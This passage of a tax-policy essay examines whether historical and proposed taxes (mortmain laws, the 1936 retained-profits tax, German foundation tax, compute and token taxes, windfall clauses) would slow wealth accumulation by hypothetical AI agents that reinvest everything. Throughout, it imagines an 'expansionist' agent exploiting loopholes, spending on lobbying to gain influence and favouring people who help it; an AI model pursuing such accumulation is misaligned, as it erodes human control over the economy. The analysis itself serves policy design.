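The average across 706 profitable corporations was 10.4 percent, the lowest that ITEP has found in more than 40 years of studies.

Expensing explains a good part, but not all, of these rates. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla together paid 4.9 percent on $315 billion of US profit, according to *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* (Gardner 2026). *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* (Wamhoff and Gardner 2026) attributes $15.3 billion of the savings to accelerated depreciation, which includes expensing, and $13.8 billion to research deductions. Without those two breaks, the companies would have paid about 14 percent. Part of the research savings is temporary, because the 2025 law let companies catch up on deductions that an earlier law had delayed. Most of the remaining savings came from stock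 options, research credits and a lower rate on some foreign sales, none of which depends on reinvesting profits.

Corporate tax receipts fell by $77 billion, or 15 percent, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The Congressional Budget Office attributed the fall to the new expensing rules, according to ITEP's *Well, That Was Fast* (2025).

The United States also has a 15 percent minimum tax on the profit that corporations with average profits above $1 billion report to shareholders. Reported profit spreads the cost of a machine over several years, so the tax would take $15 for every $100 that a large AI-run firm earned and reinvested if Congress had not let companies keep their accelerated depreciation when calculating it. Wamhoff and Gardner report that the tax seems to have had no effect on the four companies in 2025.

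Young AI companies pay even less. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI owe no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. If such a company becomes profitable, it can use its past losses to offset up to 80 percent of its taxable income each year.

Korinek and Lockwood expect the same problem with companies that AI systems run by themselves, which will report little taxable profit if they reinvest most of their surplus. They conclude that a tax on such companies would have to cover everything the companies accumulate, not only their accounting profit. For now, they favor a corporate tax with generous deductions for investment, which spares ordinary returns and takes part of any rent, such as monopoly profit. But if a firm can deduct all its investment immediately, it pays no tax on the monopoly profits it reinvests.

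Ending expensing would be the simplest way to make the existing corporate tax apply to such a firm. Deductions would then follow the rate at which machines lose value, and the firm in the example would owe $21 million a year. But people who invest would also pay more tax.

### Land and natural resources

Trammell and Patel consider land and other natural resources the least harmful things to tax. Taxing land does not reduce the amount of land, and owners cannot move land abroad. But the tax can take at most the income that land earns. If an acre rents for $1,000 a year and the tax on it is $1,100, nobody will want to own the acre. Natural resources earn about 5 percent of the world's income, so even a 100 percent tax on that income would not reach the other 95 percent.

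A land tax also does little to slow compounding, because it lowers the price of land. The firm in the example owns land worth $50 million that earns $5 million a year. An 80 percent tax takes $4 million of this. Buyers who want a 10 percent return will now pay only $10 million for the land, so the firm's wealth falls from $1 billion to $960 million. Its income falls to $96 million, which is still 10 percent of its wealth, so the tax sets the firm back about five months but doesn't change its growth rate. An agent that rents its sites would avoid this loss, since the landlord bears the tax.

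The 5 percent figure leaves out most of the value of urban land, which is expensive because people want to be near one another. Trammell and Patel think governments can raise more than 5 percent of output from land today, and might still do so from land under business parks in an automated economy. If capital could move anywhere at no cost, no site would have an advantage from its location, and the limit would return to about 5 percent. Korinek and Lockwood would add other scarce assets to the tax base, such as radio spectrum and datasets that nobody can reproduce.

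A land tax would become far more powerful if machines filled the available land and nearly all income went to landowners, as Trammell and Patel expect in the very long run. By then, an expansionist agent might already own much of the land.

### English laws against the dead hand

Medieval English lords already faced owners that never die. A lord collected a payment when a tenant died and the heir took over the land, and he controlled the land while the heir was a child. A monastery never died, so a lord whose tenant gave land to one lost this income permanently. Lawyers called such ownership mortmain, or "dead hand".

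The Statute of Mortmain of 1279 banned transfers of land to religious bodies. If someone transferred land anyway, the lord had a year to seize it, after which the right passed to the next lord up and eventually to the king. A statute of 1391 extended the ban to guilds and towns, which also never died, and to land that other people held on a monastery's behalf.

The Crown soon granted licences to break the mortmain laws and later charged for them, so the ban worked partly as a tax on acquiring land. It slowed but did not reverse the growth of church estates. Religious houses still held a large share of England's land when Henry VIII dissolved them in the 1530s. Parliament repealed the laws in 1960.

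Compound growth became a political issue after the merchant Peter Thellusson died in 1797. He left about £600,000 in a trust that was to reinvest all its income until the last of his sons, grandsons and great-grandsons then living had died, and only then pay his descendants. Contemporaries feared that the fortune would grow large enough to threaten the state. The courts upheld the will, and Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act 1800, which limited how long later trusts could reinvest their income, for example to the life of the person who set up the trust or the 21 years after that person's death.

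Thellusson's trust ran until 1856. At 4 percent a year it would have reached about £6 million, but lawsuits and poor management used up most of the growth, and the heirs received little more than the original sum. An AI manager might not make the same mistakes.

A limit of this kind works at any rate of return, because all the income has to leave the trust once the period ends. But a fortune can grow a great deal in 21 years, multiplying by about 7 at a 10 percent return and by about 250 at 30 percent. The Act also had a gap that would matter for AI. In *Re Dodwell*, reported in 1979, an English judge held that the limits did not apply to a trust that a company had set up. Parliament removed the limits from most new trusts in England and Wales in 2009, but kept a 21-year limit for charities.

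### American taxes on retained profits

In 1936 Congress added a tax on the profits companies kept. Companies owed it on top of the ordinary corporate tax, and its rate rose with the share of income a company did not pay out as dividends.

| Part of income retained | Rate |
|---|---|
| First 10% | 7% |
| Next 10% | 12% |
| Next 20% | 17% |
| Next 20% | 22% |
| Remaining 40% | 27% |

A company that retained $100 million and paid no dividends would have owed $20.5 million. Buying machines with the money did not lower the tax, because profit that a company invested in its own business still counted as retained. This tax targets a high reinvestment rate more directly than any of the other precedents.

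Companies paid out more in dividends while the tax was in force. Businesses campaigned hard against it and blamed it for the recession of 1937. They also argued that it hurt small, growing firms, which found it harder than large ones to raise money from investors. Congress reduced it to a token rate in 1938 and let it lapse at the end of 1939.

A dividend slows the growth of AI-held wealth only if the money goes to someone who will spend it or decide for themselves how to invest it. If the shareholder is another company that the same AI runs, the money stays under the AI's control.

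The accumulated earnings tax, which is still in force, is much weaker. It charges 20 percent on profits that a company retains, beyond the reasonable needs of its business, to spare its shareholders income tax. Companies do not calculate it on their own returns, so the IRS has to raise it in an audit. An expansionist agent could then show plans for new data centers, since expansion counts as a business need. If it expensed its investments, it would have little taxable income. A company without shareholders could also argue that it was not sparing anyone income tax.

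### Germany's artificial death

Since 1974, Germany has imposed a substitute inheritance tax on family foundations, due every 30 years. A family foundation is a legal entity that holds wealth mainly for the benefit of one or more families. The tax is calculated as though two children had inherited the foundation's assets, each with a tax-free allowance of €400,000. The rate reaches 30 percent when the taxable assets exceed €52 million. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the tax in 1983.

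A 30 percent tax every 30 years is equivalent to a yearly wealth tax of about 1.2 percent. At a 10 percent return, €1 billion grows to €17.4 billion between two tax dates, and the foundation keeps €12.2 billion after tax. The foundation may also pay in up to 30 equal yearly instalments at 5.5 percent interest, according to the Landesamt für Steuern Rheinland-Pfalz (2022), a state tax office. For an owner with high returns, this is a cheap loan. If the instalments fall due at the end of each year, an owner that earns 10 percent needs to set aside only about €65 at the tax date for each €100 of tax, and one that earns 30 percent needs only about €23.

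The tax has a larger loophole for businesses. An heir or foundation that receives business assets worth more than €26 million can ask for a waiver if half of its other available wealth would not cover the tax. A foundation that owned only an AI-run firm would meet this condition. A government answer to the Bundestag (2026) lists 45 waivers for 2024, ten for foundations. Its figures imply that these ten foundations owed about €615 million on about €2 billion of assets, and the tax offices waived all but about €2 million. Some of the ten waivers may have been for tax on gifts or bequests to foundations rather than for the 30-year tax.

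Legal personality can also decide whether the tax applies. PwC's *Keine Ersatzerbschaftsteuerpflicht einer im Inland nichtrechtsfähigen ausländischen Familienstiftung* describes a family foundation created under Swiss law in 1959 and always managed from Germany. The tax office billed it, but Germany's highest tax court ruled that it owed nothing because it had no legal capacity in Germany. A similar tax on AI-held wealth might miss an agent for the same reason, unless the law named whoever held the assets as the taxpayer.

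### University endowments

Since 2017 the United States has taxed the investment income of its richest private universities, which also have no natural lifespan. In 2025 Congress replaced the original 1.4 percent rate with three rates that depend on the size of the endowment per student, according to the law firm Troutman (2025).

| Endowment per student | Rate on investment income |
|---|---|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% |
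| $750,001 to $2 million | 4% |
| Over $2 million | 8% |

The new rates apply to tax years beginning in 2026 or later, so there is little evidence yet of how universities will respond. Harvard's *FAQs* confirm that Harvard will pay 8 percent and that universities with 3,000 or fewer tuition-paying students are now exempt. Partly because of that exemption, the changes raise little extra money. The Civitas Institute reports that 56 schools paid $381 million in 2023 and that congressional staff expect the changes to add $761 million over ten years.

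The tax is progressive, but even the top rate takes only 0.8 percent of an endowment's wealth if the endowment earns 10 percent. The tax applies to interest, dividends and gains on assets the university has sold, so an endowment can postpone part of it by not selling.

### Requiring the owner to spend

A US rule dating from 1969 requires private foundations to use about 5 percent of their investment assets each year for charitable purposes. A foundation that falls short pays a penalty of 30 percent of the shortfall, and then 100 percent if it still doesn't distribute the money. Many large foundations treat the minimum as a target and spend only slightly more.

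The rule roughly matches what a cautious investor might earn after inflation, so a foundation can obey it and last forever. A foundation with higher returns can obey it and still grow rapidly. The table compares the rule with the taxes above for an owner that would otherwise reinvest everything, assuming all its income is taxable.

| Rule | Growth at a 6% return | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
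| 8% tax on investment income | 5.5% | 9.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% of wealth every 30 years | 4.7% | 8.7% | 28.5% |
| US tax of 1936 on retained profits | 4.8% | 8.0% | 23.9% |
| 5% minimum spending | 1% | 5% | 25% |

The spending rule is the strictest of the four at ordinary returns, but at a 30 percent return the 1936 tax slows growth more, because it takes a share of income. Trammell and Patel's spending minimum for individuals would therefore have to be far above 5 percent or rise with returns. If everyone else reinvests half of their income and earns the same return, requiring the agent to spend half of its income would stop its wealth from growing faster than theirs at any return. Officials would then have to measure the agent's income each year, including gains on unsold assets, which would remove some of the simplicity Trammell and Patel see in the idea.

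Defining spending is harder. Trammell and Patel say foundations can largely get around the present spending minimum, and they expect some individuals to "spend" on things that are close to investment, such as research. American law already blocks the most obvious workaround, since a grant to an organization the foundation controls generally doesn't count unless that organization soon spends it. But reasonable administrative costs do count, and so do grants to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no spending minimum of their own.

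An expansionist agent would choose the spending that later brought it the most resources. It might meet a spending requirement by paying for advertising, lobbying or research, all of which could increase its wealth or influence. A tax of the same size would give it nothing in return. Lawmakers could count only gifts to people or charities outside the agent's control, which would make the requirement more like a tax whose beneficiaries the agent chooses. Even then, the agent could favor people who were likely to help it.

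Trammell and Patel also suggest a maximum spending rate for people with little wealth, to stop them from running down savings they could not rebuild. This would raise people's reinvestment rate and so narrow the growth gap, but only by limiting what those with the least could consume.

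## How much would robot, compute and token taxes slow accumulation?

Robot, compute and token taxes fall on the machines and computing power an AI uses, so an agent can owe them without consuming anything, dying, paying a dividend or reporting a profit. However, most supporters of these taxes want to protect workers and government revenue, and have chosen rates for that purpose.

A robot tax applies to buying, owning or using automated machines. A compute tax applies to the chips that run AI, or to rented time on them. A token tax applies to tokens, the small pieces of text or other data an AI model reads and writes. Businesses usually pay for AI by the token, so OnLabor, a blog about labor law, describes the price of a token as essentially a wage for machine labor. Companies that sell AI already count their customers' tokens to bill them, as an op-ed in The American Prospect points out,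 so a token tax could use the same records.

Which tax an agent pays depends on how it gets its computing power. An agent that subscribes to another company's model would pay a token tax through its subscription price. An agent that runs a freely downloadable model on its own chips buys no tokens but would owe a tax on the chips.

### Robot taxes and wages

Economists usually advise governments to tax what people earn and consume rather than the machines firms use, because a tax on machines leads firms to produce less from the same resources. The case for a robot tax rests on an exception. An income tax can't single out workers whose jobs a robot could do, because it depends only on how much people earn. A robot tax raises demand for those workers, and so raises their wages relative to everyone else's.

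*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models an economy in which robots do routine work and keep getting cheaper. Young people can train for other jobs, but older routine workers cannot. The best robot tax in the model is about 5 percent in the first decade and about 2 percent in the second. It falls to zero once the older workers have retired, because the tax would then discourage automation without protecting any workers who cannot retrain.

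Other models also produce low optimal rates. Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derive a formula based on the measured effects of robots on wages at each level of pay, which gives a tax of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, finds that the optimal tax in the United States is positive but small, and brings only small gains.

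In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that the US taxes labor at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent, and equipment and software at about 5 percent. In their model, the best rates are about 27 percent on capital and 18 percent on labor. They find that if Congress can't change those general rates, an extra tax of about 10 percent on automation would help, applied only to machines doing tasks that people still do comparatively well.

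All these rates depend on there being wages to protect. In Thuemmel's model, the best robot tax becomes negligible as robots get cheaper, even though inequality rises. Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax can fall as automation spreads. Taxes can also be used to steer inventors toward technology that helps workers, but Korinek and Lockwood find that this stops working once labor has lost most of its value. The case for these taxes would therefore be weakest in a fully automated economy, where an expansionist agent would have the largest growth advantage.

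### From an input tax to lost growth

Suppose an AI-run firm has $1 billion of capital and yearly revenue of $500 million, of which it spends $200 million on compute. It earns $100 million after all costs and reinvests all of it, so it grows by 10 percent a year. A 10 percent compute tax costs it $20 million a year. If the firm can't pass the tax on, its growth falls to 8 percent.

For a firm that reinvests everything, the lost growth is

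τ·c·v

where τ is the tax rate, c is the share of revenue the firm spends on compute, and v is its yearly revenue per dollar of capital. Here that is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 2 percentage points. If only the agent pays, the tax cancels a growth advantage D when

τ = D/(c·v)

How much these taxes slow accumulation depends on why an agent's return is high. If the firm's return triples because it sells three times as much from the same capital, it also buys three times as much compute and pays three times the tax, but if the return triples because its profit margin widens, its tax bill stays the same. The table shows the offsetting rate in both cases, assuming everyone else reinvests half of their returns.

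| Agent's return | Others' return | Growth advantage | Offsetting compute tax if the firm sells more | Offsetting compute tax if its margin widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5 points | 25% | 25% |
| 30% | 30% | 15 points | 25% | 75% |
| 30% | 6% | 27 points | 45% | 135% |

The robot-tax models produce much lower rates. If robots replaced compute in the example, the 5 percent tax in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's model would reduce the firm's growth by 1 percentage point, and Costinot and Werning's rates would reduce it by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's 10 percent tax would reduce it by at most 2 points, because the tax exempts machines doing tasks that people do poorly.

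An agent that buys its own chips would pay the tax on replacements as well as on expansion. Suppose all its capital is chips that lose 30 percent of their value a year. To grow by 10 percent a year, the agent has to buy new chips worth 40 percent of its capital. With a 10 percent tax on purchases, the same money buys chips worth only 36.4 percent of its capital, so growth falls to 6.4 percent. If the chips lost only 5 percent a year, the same tax would lower growth to 8.6 percent. A purchase tax therefore slows owners of short-lived hardware more than owners of buildings or land.

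These taxes would barely slow an agent that uses little computing power relative to its wealth. Suppose an AI manages a $1 billion share portfolio and spends $1 million a year on compute. A 10 percent tax on that spending would cost it $100,000 a year, or 0.01 percent of its wealth. The companies it invests in might pay more, which would lower its return somewhat, but it could avoid much of that cost by choosing companies that use little AI.

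### When customers pay, or agents need less compute

If the firm raises its prices enough to recover three-quarters of the tax, it loses only half a percentage point of growth instead of 2. If it recovers all of the tax, it loses no growth and its customers pay about 4 percent more. The firm could pass on the tax most easily if all its competitors also used AI and owed the same tax. If it competed with people who do the same work by hand, it would have to absorb more of the tax. Suppliers might also bear part of the tax, for example if a chip maker with large monopoly profits cut its prices to keep its customers.

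A compute tax that customers pay can even widen the gap between the agent's growth and people's. Suppose people earn 6 percent a year on their savings and spend half of it, so their wealth grows by 3 percent. If prices rise 4 percent and they keep buying the same things, their wealth grows by only 2.88 percent, while the agent's growth is unchanged. Giving people the revenue could make up for this.

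Better software also weakens the tax. Suppose the firm finds a way to do the same work with half the compute. Its tax falls to $10 million, or 1 point of growth, and it saves $100 million a year on compute. Unless competition forces it to pass the savings on to customers, its growth before tax doubles to 20 percent. The tax gives firms another reason to look for such improvements. But if the firm spent the savings on more compute, it would owe more tax again.

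Lawmakers could set a fixed charge per token instead of a percentage. A charge of $1 per million tokens is a 10 percent tax when a million tokens cost $10, but a 100 percent tax if the price falls to $1. The tax would become heavier as AI got cheaper, unless agents did the same work with fewer tokens. Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that the political candidate Tom Steyer proposed charging an unspecified "fraction of a cent" on large-scale corporate use of AI.

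### Taxing final use or taxing capital

Korinek and Lockwood classify these taxes by what they ultimately fall on. They treat a token tax as a consumption tax if it applies only when a person uses AI for their own purposes. They treat compute and robot taxes as capital taxes, because chips and robots are equipment that firms can keep building.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend different taxes for different stages of automation. In the first stage, wages dwindle but people still consume most of what the economy produces. For this stage, Korinek and Lockwood would charge a token tax through existing value added or sales taxes and exempt businesses. They would use compute and robot taxes only if something limited consumption taxes, because taxing equipment discourages investment. In the second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most output and use a growing share of it. Compute and robot taxes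 become more important, because a tax on human consumption misses what the AI systems use. Korinek and Lockwood would apply the robot tax only to robots that those systems own.

The business exemption makes sense for raising revenue, but it would exempt an expansionist agent almost completely. The agent in the example buys its tokens to run a firm, so it would owe no tax on them. Taxing business use too would slow the agent, but it would also raise costs for every human-run company that uses AI. Korinek and Lockwood also suggest exempting AI development from the compute tax, and an agent that spent heavily on improving its own software might claim that exemption.

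### Why a token tax might fade

Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to reduce inequality at first, perhaps by more than a general capital tax, because a few companies own the leading AI models. In the long run they expect the tax to become irrelevant, because in their economic model hardware becomes the bottleneck and income from AI's cognitive work shrinks as a share of output.

A simplified version of their model shows how this happens. It uses the earlier formula for capital and labor as complements, with AI's cognitive work, S, in place of labor:

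Y = 2KS/(K + S)

Here K is physical capital, including chips and robots, and S is AI work. With one unit of each, output is 1, and hardware and AI work each earn half. If K doubles while S increases tenfold, output rises to 3.33, with 83 percent of income going to hardware and 17 percent to AI work. A 10 percent tax on income from AI work would then raise 1.7 percent of output, down from 5 percent. The same tax on hardware income would raise 8.3 percent, up from 5 percent.

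Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to fade, an argument that depends on separating the price of AI software from the price of the hardware that runs it. But the price of tokens has to cover chips and electricity as well as software. If software became almost free and chips stayed scarce, most of the token price would be rent for the chips. A percentage tax on that price would then be close to a compute tax, and it might not fade. It would still miss agents that own their chips and sell no tokens, and hardware that does physical work. Growiec and colleagues also warn that AI companies can manipulate the price of their services more easily than the rental price of capital.

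Growiec and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Larsen and co-authors for governments to cap the total production of robots and compute. Companies would buy freely tradable permits at auction, and citizens would receive the revenue as a dividend. Growiec and colleagues consider this equivalent to a tax on hardware combined with a basic income, but harder to evade because companies pay before they build.

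A cap on the total stock of robots and chips would limit its growth more reliably than a fixed tax rate. If governments issued only enough permits for the stock to grow by 5 percent a year, it couldn't grow faster however profitable AI became, because higher profits would only raise the price of permits. But one agent could still outbid everyone else and own a growing share of the stock. To prevent that, governments would also have to limit how many permits each buyer could hold and find agents that bought through several companies.

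### South Korea's smaller tax credit

News reports in 2017 described a cut in a South Korean automation subsidy as the world's first robot tax. Companies that invested in automation equipment could subtract 3 to 7 percent of the cost from their corporate tax, depending on their size, and the government lowered this credit by up to 2 percentage points. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) cites an evaluation suggesting that the policy might be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

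Cutting the tax credit on machine purchases by 2 percentage points would hardly slow an expansionist agent. Suppose its machines lose a tenth of their value each year and it grows by 10 percent, so it buys new machines worth 20 percent of its capital. The cut would reduce its growth by about 0.4 percentage points. An agent that had to replace more of its machines each year to grow at the same rate would lose more.

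Two Democratic senators have proposed something similar for American data centers. According to the Tax Foundation, a research group that opposes both ideas, Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026 to stop certain AI data centers from using full expensing, and Ron Wyden made a related proposal in August. The group argues that the proposals would complicate the tax code, draw arbitrary lines between companies and perhaps drive AI investment overseas. If a firm earns 10 percent and reinvests everything, ending expensing would lower its growth rate by 2.1 percentage points, about as much as the 10 percent compute tax in the example.

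### The House token tax bill

Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on August 6, 2026. Large AI companies would pay a percentage of the value of their tokens or of their AI revenue, whichever is more. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the rates would start at 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue when unemployment is 5 percent or less, and rise with unemployment. The money would fund jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care.

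If an AI company sold the example firm $200 million of tokens and passed the 3 percent tax on in full, the firm would lose 0.6 points of growth. Canceling a 5-point advantage would require a 25 percent tax, about eight times the 3 percent rate.

The choice between taxing tokens and taxing revenue could matter for an agent that keeps its output to itself. The token tax exceeds the revenue tax when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its revenue, which could happen if it used most of its AI for its own projects or gave much of it away. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an online summary of the bill, the token tax would apply to the fair market value of the tokens a company processes. An AI-run company could therefore owe tax on tokens it never sold, although the bill excludes some research.

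Casar's office explains in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that freely downloadable models have a separate rule, under which the company using the model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A firm run by an AI from the start may never have had a workforce to reduce, so it might owe nothing, even if it grew faster than any company that had replaced its staff.

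The unemployment trigger also follows the labor market rather than the growth of AI-held wealth. PolicyRisk uses U-4, which counts people looking for work plus those who have given up because they believe there are no jobs for them. It leaves out people who have stopped looking for other reasons, such as having a basic income. If most people left the labor force for such reasons, U-4 could be low, and the tax at its lowest rate, while AI owned nearly everything.

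The House sent the bill to two committees, and it had not become law by December 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Proposals without settled rates

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill on September 24, 2026, that would tax digital advertising revenue, AI use as measured by the data it generates, and AI companies' "excess profits", according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The money would go to a fund for workers, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. Roll Call reported no tax rates and no co-sponsors, and the bill had not become law by December.

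The tax columnist Leahey (2026) points out that the bill's tax on AI use applies to "computational processing" but measures it in units of 10 kilobytes of data. An AI might compute for hours and then produce a one-word instruction to buy a company's shares, which would be far less than one unit, while a 10-megabyte video would be 1,000 units. If the tax counts only generated data, an agent that makes investment decisions would owe almost nothing. The excess profits tax might apply to that agent, but only if the law counted reinvested profits.

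Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a tax on AI companies based partly on how much energy their data centers use. Osmonbekov describes this as a call, not a bill, and gives no rate. Growiec and colleagues consider energy easier to tax than robots because electricity meters already measure it. But if electricity made up a tenth of the cost of compute, even a 100 percent electricity tax would slow the example firm only as much as the 10 percent compute tax. Virginia's lawmakers have gone further than Congress, approving what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen.

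Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates first proposed a robot tax in 2017. He returned to the idea in August 2026 and extended it to AI tokens, according to *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026). Gates points out that an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually deduct the cost of a robot immediately. He wants the tax to slow the move away from human labor "a little" and pay for retraining, while sparing uses such as cheaper medicine. Pringle gives no rate for the tax.

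The former Treasury secretary Larry Summers called Bill Gates's 2017 proposal to tax robots "protectionism against progress". The economist Robert Seamans warned that it would discourage investment and could reduce hiring where robots and workers complement each other. Gates now replies that faster innovation will make some inefficiency acceptable.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, traces current calls for a compute tax to Gates's original idea. It reports that supporters want to slow AI's rise as well as protect tax revenue. Slowing AI's rise is closer to the goal of slowing AI-held wealth, but it would justify a much higher rate than the bills in Congress propose. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said the company would be willing to pay a 10 percent tax on its use of AI tokens, according to Osmonbekov.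 That is several times the starting rates in Casar's bill, but less than half the rate needed to cancel even the smallest growth advantage in the table.

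## Do windfall commitments and public stakes slow growth or only share it?

A windfall clause is a company's commitment, made long before it expects a huge profit, to donate part of its profits above a very high threshold. Governments can also take a public stake in a company by taking some of its shares. People who propose these measures mostly want to spread the gains from AI, and many try hard to leave companies free to keep investing.

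### How the Windfall Clause works

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, defines the threshold as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A fixed dollar sum might look modest after decades of fast growth. The report's illustrative rates work like income tax brackets.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket to donate |
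|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profit equaled 2 percent of world output would owe nothing on the part of its profit below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, and 20 percent on the part between 1 and 2 percent. That comes to 0.209 percent of world output, or about a tenth of the company's profit. With world output at roughly $115 trillion a year, the company would earn $2.3 trillion and donate $240 billion.

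In 2020, only Saudi Aramco earned enough profit to leave the lowest bracket. Alphabet's US profit of $144.4 billion in 2025 would also put it in the second bracket, but it would donate only about $300 million.

The clause is a contract between the company and a distributor, an organization that would hand out the money. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would enforce it, because they often enforce pledges to charities even when the donor gets nothing in return. A shareholder might still object that directors have no right to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts judge a decision by its expected cost at the time. They give the example of a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but the expected cost in 2019 was only about $649 million, after discounting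 at 10 percent a year. This is about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. If anything, the comparison exaggerates how expensive the clause is, because it sets the cost of a permanent commitment against one year's gifts.

A company might sign a windfall clause to win goodwill, attract researchers or make governments less inclined to tax or seize its assets. These benefits would start immediately, and the company might never have to pay. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a reason based on a model of companies racing to build transformative AI. If no company is clearly ahead, an early clause can improve both safety and every company's expected payoff. But a company that sees a windfall coming has much more to lose by signing, so O'Keefe and colleagues consider the project urgent.

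### Growth without profit

A windfall clause that depends on profit requires no donation from a company that reports no profit. Suppose an AI-run company has revenue equal to 3 percent of world output and spends it all on research, training new models, renting computing power and undercutting rivals' prices. Accountants generally deduct such costs immediately, so the company reports no profit and donates nothing while its market share grows.

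A company that bought data centers, by contrast, might report a large profit and owe a donation, because the clause uses the profit in its financial statements, where the tax rules on expensing don't apply.

O'Keefe and colleagues foresee that companies might hold profits down through unnecessary capital spending. They see promise in basing the donation on a company's stock market value instead, which managers cannot easily push down without upsetting shareholders. An AI-run company with no outside shareholders would have no market price to base the donation on, and no outside investors to object if it lowered its own value.

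Even when the clause applies, it slows growth only a little. A company that earns 30 percent a year and reinvests everything would still grow by about 27 percent after donating a tenth of its profit. The share donated rises with profit, but it could not exceed 47 percent even if one company's profit equaled the whole world's output. The company would have to donate 50 percent to grow as slowly as owners who earn the same return and reinvest half of it. A signatory would therefore keep outgrowing those owners at any size, unless the recipients saved much of the money.

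O'Keefe and colleagues did not design the clause to slow growth. One of their criteria is that signatories should stay competitive and not have to cut reinvestment to unacceptably low levels. They also worry that investors would prefer companies that had not signed. To prevent this, they suggest signatories could donate shares instead of cash, or bonds that convert into shares after a windfall.

If signatories donate cash, they grow more slowly and companies that refused to sign overtake them. If they donate shares, they stay competitive because no money leaves the company, but for the same reason the donation doesn't slow their growth. A voluntary clause could slow growth without putting signatories at a disadvantage only if nearly every serious competitor signed it.

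### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It capped the returns of the subsidiary's investors, at 100 times their investment for those in the first round. Returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The caps limited payments to investors but not the size of the company, which could reinvest as much as it liked. An investment that grows by 30 percent a year takes about 18 years to multiply a hundredfold, so the first-round cap might not have affected anyone for a long time.

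OpenAI replaced this arrangement on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion, according to the board chair's announcement, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's stake at 26 percent and Microsoft's at roughly 27 percent, with employees and other investors holding the rest. All now own ordinary stock that rises in value with the company. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* confirms that the change removed the profit cap.

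As a simplified example, suppose investors had put in $10 billion under a hundredfold cap. They could receive at most $1 trillion, and the nonprofit would receive everything above that.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

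The foundation does better with shares if OpenAI is moderately successful, and much worse if it earns an enormous windfall. A warrant narrows the difference somewhat by giving the foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit gave up most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Whether the exchange was fair depends on how likely a windfall was, but OpenAI gave up the part of its structure meant for a windfall after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

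The OpenAI Foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. It could raise this money by selling some of its shares to other investors, which would take nothing out of the company. OpenAI's growth would slow only if the company paid dividends or bought back the shares. The foundation could insist on either, since it appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

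### Founders' pledges

Founders can also promise to give away their own fortunes. O'Keefe and colleagues cite two precedents. Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge promise to donate more than half their wealth, but the promise isn't legally binding. The Founders Pledge is binding, but it covers a percentage of what entrepreneurs receive when they sell their shares, so a founder who never sells owes nothing.

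Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the Giving Pledge in 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. Gifts on this scale would greatly reduce the founders' fortunes and could do a lot of good. But they would not slow the companies' growth, because a charity that receives shares has the same claim on the growing assets as the founder who donated them.

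### A tax paid in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. Under the Senate text, a company would owe a tax once it had more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robots. It would pay the tax by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the company's shares. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business.

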